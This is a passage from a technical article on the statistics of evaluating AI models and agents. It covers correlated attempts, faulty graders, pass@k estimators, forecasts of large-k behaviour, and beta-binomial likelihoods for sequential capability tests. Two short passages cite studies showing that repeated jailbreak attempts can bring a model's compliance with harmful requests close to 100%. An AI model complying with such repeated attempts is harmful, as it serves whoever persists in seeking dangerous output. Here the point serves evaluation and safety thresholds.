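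*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 agent runs on software tasks and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different strategies. Attempts that continue from the same saved beginning may therefore share the decisive choice, even if that beginning is short.

Attempts in the same session can also share the state of the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, although the company hadn't measured this formally. It did measure the effect of computing resources on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits.

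Differences between sessions are a particular problem for a sequential test because it may finish within one session. Conditions that are favourable throughout the test raise the false-pass rate, just as a single favourable wording does. Alternating between sessions would help average out these differences. But if the provider replaced the model during the test, the averaged result would describe a mixture of two models, so the evaluator should start again.

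A stored copy of an old response isn't a new attempt. Prompt caching is different, because the server saves only its processing of the prompt and still generates a new answer.

### A grader that accepts every answer to one item

Suppose a faulty grader accepts any answer to one item, and the model can never solve that item. Ten attempts would give ten false passes. In the worked example, these would add 5 to the test's running sum, equivalent to odds of 148 to 1 in favour of the higher ability. They should add zero, because every model would pass the item. If this were the first item, the test would stop after six attempts and pass the model.

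If one item in twenty had this fault, a test with one attempt per item would wrongly pass the weak model 9.8% of the time. With ten attempts per item, the rate would be 16.4%, even if attempts at the other items were independent. A grader that rejected every answer to these items would wrongly fail strong models at the same rates.

Calibration can remove the error if the same faulty grader marked the reference models, because the item then looks so easy that a pass adds almost nothing to the sum. Calibration doesn't help if the fault appeared later, or if it affects only the kind of answer that the new model gives.

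Grading faults can have large effects on scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, grading may not account for the whole increase.

A grader that is itself a language model may share the tested model's mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied tasks in which one agent hands its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures. The second agent wasn't grading the first, but the result is a reason to use a different model as the grader.

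### Measured consistency between runs

Recent studies have found that the consistency of agents varies widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly used 64 runs per question and reported the intraclass correlation, another name for the total correlation. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents.

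One of the paper's standard error formulas nevertheless treats all runs as independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.6, it gives about a sixth of the correct standard error for an average over new questions. The paper's later formula avoids this mistake by separating variation between questions from variation within them.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on 500 software tasks, running each combination ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent passed 34.4% of single attempts and passed all five of five attempts on 15.5% of tasks. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would pass all five attempts on 0.5% of tasks.

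Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, outcome consistency. They calculate (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the observed success rate, then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half the runs pass. Across 15 models, they found that reliability, measured partly by outcome consistency, had improved only slightly as capability rose.

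Outcome consistency can't replace the correlation in the effective-number formula. Wiedmann and colleagues measured whether runs reached a minimum score and found consistencies from 0.73 for estimating galaxy distances to 0.99 for classifying DNA sequences. But nearly every completed run on the DNA task reached the minimum, so the runs were almost certain to agree. The published figures imply a correlation of at most about 0.2 between runs of the same configuration on that task, compared with about 0.6 on the galaxy task.

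None of these measures can show why runs agree. Difficult questions, leftover files and a faulty grader can all produce the same total correlation.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Comparing success rates by attempt number can reveal feedback or leftover state. The comparison must cover the same items at each attempt, because if testing stops at the first success, the model makes later attempts only at items it has already failed. It also needs many items. With 200 items, a success rate of 50% and a total correlation of 0.5 between attempts, the difference between first and second attempts has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

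Equal success rates don't rule out a Markov chain, because a chain can leave the average unchanged. Three attempts per item allow a further check. If attempts are exchangeable, the orders pass-pass-fail, pass-fail-pass and fail-pass-pass are equally common. With α = β = 0.5, pass-fail-pass is a third as common as either of the others.

An evaluator can check for changes between sessions by repeating the same items on several days and comparing the variation in scores with what chance would produce. For the agent that passed 34.4% of attempts, chance could give a standard deviation of at most 2.1 percentage points between runs of 500 tasks. The observed value was 1.5, which shows no sign of large shifts affecting whole runs, although ten runs were too few to rule out small ones. Long, identical answers at a positive temperature suggest that the server is returning stored copies.

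An evaluator can test whether the reset works by rerunning a sample of attempts in new containers and in reverse order. If the reset fails and the evaluator can't fix it, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between runs or treating the connected runs as one unit.

To check the grader, the evaluator can submit a known correct solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail, for every item. Items on which every attempt has the same result are worth checking with a second grader or a human reader, particularly if the result is unexpected given the item's difficulty. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

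## Scoring an item by pass@k

Even when attempts are fresh and the grader is sound, an evaluator has to decide how to combine several results on one item. A common choice is to count the item as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The probability of this is pass@k. If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its items.

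### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Running exactly k attempts and recording whether any of them passed gives a noisy result. They instead ran n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counted the c successes, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

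where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only fails. Any particular group has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only fails, so the average share over all groups is (1 − p)^k too. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever p is.

Suppose one of ten attempts at an item succeeds and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. The ten attempts can form 252 groups of five, and 126 of those groups leave out the success, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

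Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 straight into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41. Estimates made this way are too low on average. Because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, an observed rate that is too low by chance raises the estimated chance that all k attempts fail by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. This bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve merely because the evaluator ran it more often. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

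The unbiased estimator can still be noisy. If n equals k, it can only be 0 or 1, and for an item with p = 0.1 and k = 10, its standard deviation is 0.48, compared with 0.19 when n = 40. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends setting n to two to four times k. The attempts have to be separate, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that count the unit tests run on a single program as n.

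### At least one success, a majority or all

An evaluator could also require all k attempts to succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced this measure as pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where an agent has to be reliable. The unbiased estimator of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). A third option is majority voting, in which the grader marks only the model's most common answer. The table compares the three measures for five attempts at an item with only one possible wrong answer.

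| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of five | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.9% | below 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| 0.9 | above 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

Unless p, the chance of passing on a single attempt, is 0 or 1, more attempts raise the chance that at least one passes and lower the chance that all pass. Majority voting makes an item's more likely result even more likely. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win the vote even when p is well below 0.5.

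Small samples can make the difference between pass@k and pass^k look larger than it is. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and the estimators give a pass@8 of 100% and a pass^8 of 2.2%. The paper describes the second figure as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The pass^8 estimator is right on average only because it gives 20% after nine successes and 100% after ten.

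The difference between the measures also depends on how success varies across items. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of 48 tasks and all three times on 31.2%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, a pass@3 of 54.2% would correspond to a success rate of 23% per attempt, and the model would have succeeded all three times on only about 1% of tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that an agent's chance of k successes in a row on one task is its single-attempt rate to the power k only if the runs are independent. Applying this formula to the average rate over all tasks gives the wrong result even with independent runs, because the success rate differs between tasks.

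Both estimators also require attempts to be exchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that attempts are exchangeable when nothing carries over from earlier ones to later ones, so neither estimator suits retries with feedback.

### One response per item, on a different curve

In a sequential test, pass@k scoring turns the k attempts at an item into a single pass or fail. The test then counts items rather than attempts, so a model can't gain several points from one lucky item.

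The probability of passing an item is no longer the one in the item bank, however. If attempts are independent given θ and b, the new curve is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the value on the Rasch curve. Substituting the Rasch formula gives

1 − 1/(1 + exp(θ − b))^k.

The pass@k probability equals 50% when exp(θ − b) = 2^(1/k) − 1. For k = 10, this gives θ − b = ln(0.0718) = −2.63. A model therefore has an even chance of passing an item whose difficulty exceeds its ability by 2.63 units, although each attempt succeeds only 6.7% of the time. If the evaluator required all ten attempts to succeed, the model's ability would have to exceed the item's difficulty by 2.63 units for an even chance of passing, which corresponds to a single-attempt success rate of 93.3%.

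A test that kept the old curves would be useless. In the worked example, the weak model passes 37.75% of attempts but 99.1% of items under pass@10, so if each pass still added 0.5 to the running sum, the model would almost certainly pass the test.

Using the correct curve for the same items restores the guarantee but makes the test very long, because weak and strong models both pass nearly every item. A pass adds only 0.009 to the sum and a fail subtracts 5.0, so a pass verdict takes at least 338 items, even if the model passes every one.

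The test works better with harder items. With difficulties 2.63 units above the bar, a pass adds 0.66 and a fail subtracts 0.69. For the weak model, each item then provides about 1.8 times as much evidence on average as an item in the original test, but it takes about eight attempts, even if the evaluator stops at the first success. Pass@10 is therefore an inefficient way to measure single-attempt ability when attempts are independent given θ and b. It makes more sense if items are scarce or if the bar is defined in terms of pass@10.

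### Why the old calibration can't simply be shifted

Residual correlation makes the shift smaller. If a model always passes some items and always fails the rest, extra attempts never turn a fail into a pass, so the curve doesn't move. The next table assumes that the success probabilities of items with the same difficulty follow a beta distribution.

| Residual correlation | Single-attempt rate at which pass@10 is 50% | Shift of the 50% point |
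|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 2.63 |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 2.42 |
| 0.16 | 11.2% | 2.07 |
| 0.50 | 22.2% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

The studies of repeated attempts described earlier measured total correlations, so an evaluator doesn't know which row applies. The top two rows alone differ by 0.21 units, a large error in a test whose two abilities are one unit apart.

The curve also changes shape, so a Rasch curve moved by 2.63 units fits it only roughly. With independent attempts, the log-odds of passing rise by about one for each unit of ability on very hard items, as under the Rasch model, but by almost ten on very easy ones.

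The safer course is to score the reference models by pass@k as well and fit new curves to the results. The reference models and the candidate should be tested with the same k and the same temperature, which may differ from the temperature used for single attempts. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The sequential test also needs a pass or a fail for each item. If the evaluator runs more than k attempts, the unbiased estimator gives a fraction, which Wald's sum can't use directly.

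Recalibration corrects the test's error rates for pass@k scoring, but the bar still has a different meaning than before. A model at the 50% point with no residual correlation fails 93 attempts in 100. A pass verdict then means that the model can succeed when given repeated attempts, but a user who runs it once should still expect a failure.

### Why an average success rate doesn't determine pass@k

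Many published results give only a model's average success rate on single attempts, which isn't enough to calculate pass@k. Suppose one model passes each of ten items with probability 0.1 on every attempt, while another always passes one item and never passes the other nine. Both have an average success rate of 10%, but the first model's pass@10 is 65% and the second's is 10%.

For a given average success rate s, pass@k is highest, at 1 − (1 − s)^k, when all items have the same success probability, and lowest, at s, when every probability is 0 or 1. Average success rate and pass@k can therefore rank models in opposite orders. A model that always passes two of the ten items and never passes the others has twice the average rate of the first model, but its pass@10 is 20%.

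The average success rate and the correlation between attempts don't determine pass@k when k is large, because pass@k then depends on how many items have success probabilities very close to zero. The weak model in the worked example has an average success rate of 37.75%. With a total correlation of 0.16, its success probability could be 0.571 on half the items and 0.184 on the other half, or it could follow a beta distribution across items. Pass@10 is similar in the two cases, at 93.4% and 92.5%. But the chance of failing all of 100 attempts on an item is less than one in a billion in the first case and 0.14% in the second.

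### How pass@k grows with k

On a single item, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.3775, it falls below one in a billion billion after 100 attempts. The average over a benchmark improves much more slowly. It often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in k multiplies the share of unsolved items by the same factor.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the variation in difficulty among items. As k grows, the model soon solves the easy items, and the remaining failures come from items with very low success probabilities. If the success probabilities across items follow a beta distribution with parameters u and v, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−u).

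In the earlier beta-binomial example, where u = 0.3775, the expected share of items still unsolved is 62% after one attempt, 29% after 10, 12% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. Once the number of attempts is large, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 42% of the previously unsolved items unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent u exactly when the density of items near zero behaves like p^(u − 1). They tested this on mathematics problems attempted by the Pythia models and on attempts to make several leading AI systems comply with harmful requests, known as jailbreaking. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while most of the averages followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data because it complied with every request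 within the number of attempts allowed. It had no group of very hard requests to slow the decline, so its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

### Predicting large k from few attempts

The unbiased estimator doesn't work when k exceeds the number of attempts per item. Evaluators who want pass@1000 from a few dozen attempts have often drawn a straight line through the values for smaller k on logarithmic axes and extended it.

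Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the values on the line differ in precision and aren't independent, since they come from the same attempts. A power law may also appear only at values of k beyond the data. In their tests, extending the line often gave pass rates above 100%.

They instead fit the beta-binomial model to the number of successes on each item and calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also spend more attempts on hard items, because pass@1000 is almost the same whether an easy item has a success rate of 25% or 75%. At each step, they attempt the item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the item with the fewest attempts.

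The tests covered programming problems, mathematics problems and jailbreaking requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each item as the reference. Across models and datasets, the method's predictions for k between 10 and 1,000 were the closest to the reference. The method assumes fresh attempts with fixed success probabilities. Even with unlimited attempts, its prediction can converge to the wrong value if the beta distribution doesn't fit the benchmark.

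*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per item generally can't determine pass@k for any k above n, however many items the evaluator adds, because different distributions of success probabilities can produce exactly the same pattern of success counts. At n = 64, for example, a uniform distribution gives the same pattern as a particular distribution concentrated on a limited number of values. The share of items still unsolved after k attempts falls as 1/(k + 1) under the uniform distribution, but eventually falls exponentially under the other.

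They measured the ambiguity on records of 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama 3 models. With 16 attempts per problem and no sampling error in the counts, the unsolved share at k = 1,000 could still vary by a factor of 1.5 to 2,612, depending on model and benchmark. On the MATH benchmark, 64 attempts reduced the range to about 3%.

Singh and Singh also found that the beta-binomial forecast failed badly in one case, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. One problem, with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, accounted for practically all the failures at large k, while every other problem had a success rate above 20%. A smooth beta curve cannot represent one isolated hard problem, and the forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, even after allowing for uncertainty in the recorded rates. On the other three combinations of model and benchmark, it overstated the failures,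 exceeding the top of the plausible range by 4.5% to 29%. The beta-binomial method is therefore most trustworthy when difficulty varies smoothly across the benchmark.

An evaluator can report bounds without assuming any distribution of success probabilities across items. If the expected share of items unsolved after n attempts is q, the expected share after k > n attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. For example, if ten attempts leave 30% of items unsolved, pass@100 is at least 70% and could be almost 100%. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, also concludes that when k is much larger than n, the data support only a lower bound, because an item the model has never solved may still have a small positive success probability. Such data can therefore show that a model's pass@1000 is above a threshold, but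 can rarely show that it is below one.

### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator scoring an item by pass@k can stop as soon as one attempt succeeds, since later attempts can't change the score. An evaluator who stops this way would be wrong to also report one success in N attempts as a success rate of 1/N.

With a true rate of 0.5, half of all items succeed at once and get a reported rate of 100%. A quarter get 50%, an eighth get 33%, and so on. The average is

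−p ln p / (1 − p),

which is 0.69 for p = 0.5. For p = 0.1, it is 0.26, more than twice the true rate. Adding items doesn't help, because every item has the same upward bias. If the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance, the plain success rate is unbiased. Another solution is to continue until the second success and report 1/(N − 1), which is also right on average.

Dividing all successes by all attempts creates the opposite error when items differ, because hard items take more attempts. If half the items have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%, the first success takes 5.6 attempts on average, so the pooled rate is about 18%, although the average success rate across items is 50%.

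Without a maximum number of attempts, the problem can be worse. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, show that the average number of attempts until the first success is infinite if unsolved items follow a power law with an exponent below 1, which they describe as the more common case for language models. The pooled rate would then drift towards zero as the evaluator added items. They recommend that users who want to solve as many problems as possible make one attempt at each problem in turn and drop those already solved.

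### What ten failures leave open

An item that a model fails ten times in a row can look impossible for it. But a model with a success rate of 26% would do this about one time in twenty. The 95% upper limit on p after n failures and no successes is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or 25.9% for n = 10. At that rate, the model's pass@10 is 95%, so ten failures don't even rule out that ten fresh attempts would usually succeed.

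For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 consecutive failures, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The limit applies only to a single item chosen in advance. If a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt on each of 100 items, it will fail all ten of its attempts on about 11 of them. An evaluator who picks out those items afterwards can't apply the limit to each one.

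### The case against ranking models by pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k ranks models unreliably when attempts are limited. They ran each model 80 times on four small sets of competition mathematics problems and used the ranking by average success rate over all 80 runs as the reference. They then measured how quickly rankings based on fewer runs approached it.

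The paper's own method is Bayesian. It starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible and updates as results come in. With this starting point, it always ranks models in the same order as their average success rates, so comparing it with pass@k amounts to comparing the plain average with pass@k.

The average did better than pass@k. With ten runs, its rankings had a correlation above 0.90 with the reference ranking on all four sets, where 1 means identical order. In a comparison of 11 models, the average took a mean of 44.2 runs to settle permanently on the reference ranking for HMMT'25 and 27.1 for BrUMO'25. The best results for pass@k, with k equal to 2, 4 or 8, were 69.5 and 48.5 runs. On AIME'25, even the average often failed to settle within 80 runs, and with 20 models it didn't settle on any of the sets.

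Part of this advantage comes from the reference, which is itself an average success rate, so the comparison measures how well pass@k reproduces a ranking by averages. If one model has a lower average than another but is more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts, pass@8 correctly ranks it higher by its own standard, yet the comparison counts that ranking as an error. In the paper's simulations, all the measures eventually agreed on the ranking, which suggests that noise also contributed to the slower convergence of pass@k. The results give good reason to prefer the average for judging which model succeeds more often, but they don't show that pass@k is a poor measure of whether a model can succeed within k attempts.

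Hariri and colleagues also object that the variance of pass@k has no closed formula, but an evaluator can calculate it for one item as a finite sum over the possible numbers of successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's distribution and variance for finite samples.

A large k can also hide differences between models. If two models have success rates of 30% and 50% on every item, their pass@10 is 97.2% and 99.9%. On very hard items, a large k widens the gap instead: rates of 1% and 3% become 9.6% and 26.3%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, partly because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by luck. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@10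 of 94%. Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers at random, a model that can't solve an item still passes it 9.6% of the time at k = 10 and 63% of the time at k = 100.

### When the bar concerns a persistent user

Some capability thresholds concern what a determined person could obtain from a model. If someone needs only one working result and can run the model a thousand times, a low average success rate is little reassurance. Kazdan and colleagues note that repeated attempts can bring the success rate of jailbreaks close to 100%, and that providers serve hundreds of millions of users a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise argues that a model that will receive a million queries needs an evaluation that accounts for one-in-a-million events. Such an event has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in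 a million independent queries.

For such a threshold, pass@k is closer to the right measure than the average if the user can recognize a success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k attempts. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of their programming problems in one attempt. It solved 77.5% when they generated 100 attempts and used the unit tests to choose among them, but 44.5% when they chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. A user may get most of the benefit of repeated attempts if they can run and test the programs, but much less than pass@k implies if they can't check the results.

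A persistent user could also have a higher chance of success than pass@k. The formula assumes fresh attempts at the same prompt, but a user can reword the request, show the model its error or build on a partial solution. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their predictions. To set a threshold that covers these methods, the evaluator can count a whole fixed-length session, including feedback, as one attempt.

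## Likelihood ratios that allow for correlated attempts

Pass@k scoring stops a test from counting one item several times, but it also changes what the bar means. If the bar concerns single attempts and the evaluator has run each item m times, the results can enter the sequential test in four main ways: keeping only the first attempt, taking the majority result for each item, counting every attempt with a binomial likelihood, or counting every attempt with a beta-binomial likelihood.

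### What each method assumes and discards

Keeping only one attempt per item requires no assumption about the residual correlation ρ, because every response then comes from a different item. In the worked example, the false-pass rate is 4.7% whatever ρ is. However, this method discards the other m − 1 results for each item.

The majority result also gives one response per item, but it discards the margin, so three passes in five count as much as five in five. It also needs its own curve. Suppose the items are easier than the bar, with b = −1, and attempts are independent. The weak model passes 62% of attempts but passes a majority of five attempts on 72% of items. A test that kept the single-attempt curve would wrongly pass it almost half the time. Fitting the curve to the reference models' majority results, with the same m, avoids this problem.

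A binomial likelihood gives c passes in m attempts a probability proportional to P^c(1 − P)^(m−c), where P is the value on the curve. In a likelihood ratio, this is the same as entering every attempt as a separate response. The binomial likelihood uses all the results but assumes that ρ is zero.

The beta-binomial likelihood also uses the full count and discards only the order of the results, which contains no information if the attempts are exchangeable. It assumes that the model's success probabilities on items of a given difficulty follow a beta distribution with mean P and a known ρ.

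The next table shows what five attempts at one item add to the running sum in the worked example when ρ = 0.5. The values for two, one and no passes are those for three, four and five passes with the opposite sign. The last column is the binomial value divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 3 here.

| Passes in five attempts | First attempt only | Majority | Binomial | Beta-binomial | Binomial divided by 3 |
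|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +2.50 | +0.89 | +0.83 |
| 4 | +0.50 or −0.50 | +0.55 | +1.50 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.50 or −0.50 | +0.55 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.17 |

### Deriving the beta-binomial ratio

The chain rule from the start of the derivation of Wald's test still applies, but the later factors now depend on earlier results for the same item. If a model has passed c of its first t attempts at an item, the beta-binomial probability that it passes the next one is

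((1 − ρ)P + ρc) / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

This is a weighted average of P and the model's success rate on the item so far, c/t. With ρ = 0, past results have no influence, and with ρ = 1, the model repeats its first result.

The denominator is the same for both abilities, so it cancels in the ratio. If P₊ and P₋ are the values on the curve at θ₊ and θ₋, a pass adds

ln[((1 − ρ)P₊ + ρc) / ((1 − ρ)P₋ + ρc)],

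where c is the number of earlier passes on that item. For a fail, 1 − P₊ and 1 − P₋ replace P₊ and P₋, and the number of earlier fails replaces c. The evaluator can update the sum after every attempt, and Wald's limits stay the same.

In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, the first pass on an item adds 0.50, as before. The next four add 0.16, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, so five passes in five attempts add 0.89 instead of 2.5. A model that passes every attempt reaches the upper limit of 2.94 on its 16th attempt, the first on a fourth item. With the binomial count, the test would stop after six attempts, on the second item.

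If the assumptions hold, the false-pass rate is at most 5%. If the evaluator checks the sum only after all five attempts at an item, the test takes about 15 items on average for a model at either ability, compared with 22 if the evaluator keeps only one attempt per item and 21 if the evaluator keeps only the majority result. Five attempts at an item provide 1.70 times as much evidence as one attempt, close to the effective number of attempts, 5/3.

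Dividing the binomial sum by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives a similar test here. A model that passes every attempt again reaches the limit on the fourth item, and the false-pass rate is at most 5.1% if the evaluator checks the sum after each item. But the scaled sum isn't a likelihood ratio, so Wald's argument doesn't guarantee this result in other cases. The scaled sum gives too much weight to mixed results, as the table shows, and too little to long runs of identical results. After 100 straight passes on one item, it is 0.99, compared with 1.62 for the beta-binomial sum.

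The beta-binomial sum still grows so slowly on a single item that reaching the upper limit would take more than 20,000 consecutive passes. This protects a test whose selection rule keeps returning to the same item. In an earlier example, a weak model had a 57% success rate on half the items, and a test that stayed on one of these items passed the model 85% of the time. With the correct ρ of 0.16, the beta-binomial sum on such an item settles near 0.37, far from either limit.

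### Binomial models of AI agents

Current item response analyses of repeated attempts mostly use the binomial count. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* notes that, as a result, N trials on an item carry N times the Fisher information of one trial. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter. This is correct for the model's success probability on that item, but for the model's ability it is correct only if ρ is zero.

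*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a binomial Rasch model to the results of eleven AI agents that each made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which involved finding and repairing security flaws in a software project. Because every agent made the same number of attempts at every task, ranking the agents by fitted ability gives the same order as ranking them by average success rate. Correlation between attempts has little effect on such a ranking, but it matters more in a sequential test, which uses the size of the likelihood ratio to decide when to stop.

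In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a binomial two-parameter model for 13 language models that attempted each of 84 game-development tasks 16 times. For 54.7% of the pairs of language model and task, all 16 attempts had the same result. Such results push the estimated difficulty towards plus or minus infinity, so they entered 0 passes as 0.5 and 16 as 15.5, and used a prior distribution to limit the estimates further.

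The scale of the fit depended heavily on that prior. With a looser prior, the median discrimination fell from 1.96 to 0.42, but the order of the tasks hardly changed, so Turkel and colleagues rely only on the order. A sequential test couldn't rely on the order alone, because an item's discrimination determines how far each response moves the sum.

Another analysis by Turkel and colleagues is direct evidence against zero residual correlation. In a two-parameter model, two language models of equal ability have the same chance of success on every task. Turkel and colleagues compared the five leading models, whose average success rates were between 50.6% and 51.7%. For each pair, they counted the tasks on which the two models' results differed significantly. The median was 17 of the 84 tasks, compared with an average of 0.6 in simulations that gave both models the same success probability on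 each task.

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, were 0.1 percentage points apart on average but differed on 17 tasks, where one model did better on eight and the other on nine. Because departures from the curve are this common, 16 attempts at a task can't count as 16 independent observations of ability.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried both the majority result and the binomial count on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They predicted which tasks an agent would solve and measured accuracy as the chance that a successful run had a higher predicted probability than a failed one. Predictions from task descriptions and solutions were about equally accurate with either method. An item response model fitted to all the data, including the results it had to predict, scored about 0.02 lower with the binomial count. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to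 the evaluation, where a single prediction for a task has to match both its passes and its fails.

This comparison provides little evidence about which likelihood suits a sequential test. The accuracy measure depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it can't detect overconfidence. The majority rule counts a tie as a pass. With four independent attempts and a 50% success rate, an agent would pass 69% of tasks under this rule, which is another reason to calibrate majority results separately.

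*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the observed success rate on an item as a draw from a beta distribution whose mean lies on the curve. This method needed far fewer reference models to calibrate items reliably than pass-fail responses did. But the basic formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so a success rate of 60% has the same weight after five attempts as after 500. A beta-binomial model includes the number of attempts and can also handle rates of exactly 0 or 1, where a beta density is usually zero or infinite.

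*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared the binomial and beta-binomial likelihoods on a related problem, in which a language model repeatedly judges the same answer. It fitted both to the judgements and checked the estimated error rates against human labels. The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. On one of the two datasets, its intervals were about twelve times narrower than those of the beta-binomial model.

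The beta-binomial model was better but not reliable everywhere. It underestimated the total error rate in 26 of the 42 settings. On the harder dataset, its interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value in only 57% of settings.

### A beta-binomial model of METR's time horizons

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) apply the beta-binomial likelihood to AI agents. They reanalyse data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it solves with 50% probability. The data cover repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 tasks from 79 families of similar tasks.

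Their full model has three layers. The first is a Rasch-type curve for the average chance of success:

ln(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) = θ_j − βb_i,

where θ_j is the ability of system j, b_i is the difficulty of task i, and β is a slope shared by all systems.

The second layer models a task's difficulty as the sum of a smooth increasing function of the logarithm of its human time, an effect shared by its family, and an effect specific to the task. The two effects are random with mean zero, and their variances can change with human time. The family effect lets tasks in a family all be harder or easier than expected from their human time.

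The third layer lets each system's actual success probability on a task, p_ij, differ from the curve's value, P_ij. It draws p_ij from a beta distribution with parameters P_ijφ and (1 − P_ij)φ, where φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ. Given difficulty and ability, two runs of the same system on the same task then have correlation ρ, which is the same for all systems.

Nguyen and Fithian accept that separate runs are independent draws, but they reject independence given only difficulty and ability, because those two numbers don't fully describe how a particular system interacts with a particular task. As evidence, they report that every run had the same result in 83% of system-task pairs, while a simpler model that treats runs as independent given human time predicts about 60%.

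Part of that gap must come from differences in difficulty between tasks, because the simpler model gives all tasks that take humans the same time the same chance of success. The paper doesn't report the fitted value of ρ, which would show how much correlation remains once each task has its own difficulty.

In the fit, ρ reduces the weight of combinations with many runs. If ρ were 0.5, a combination's six runs would count as about 1.7 independent runs in the estimate of a system's ability. A binomial fit would give a combination with six runs six times the weight of one with a single run.

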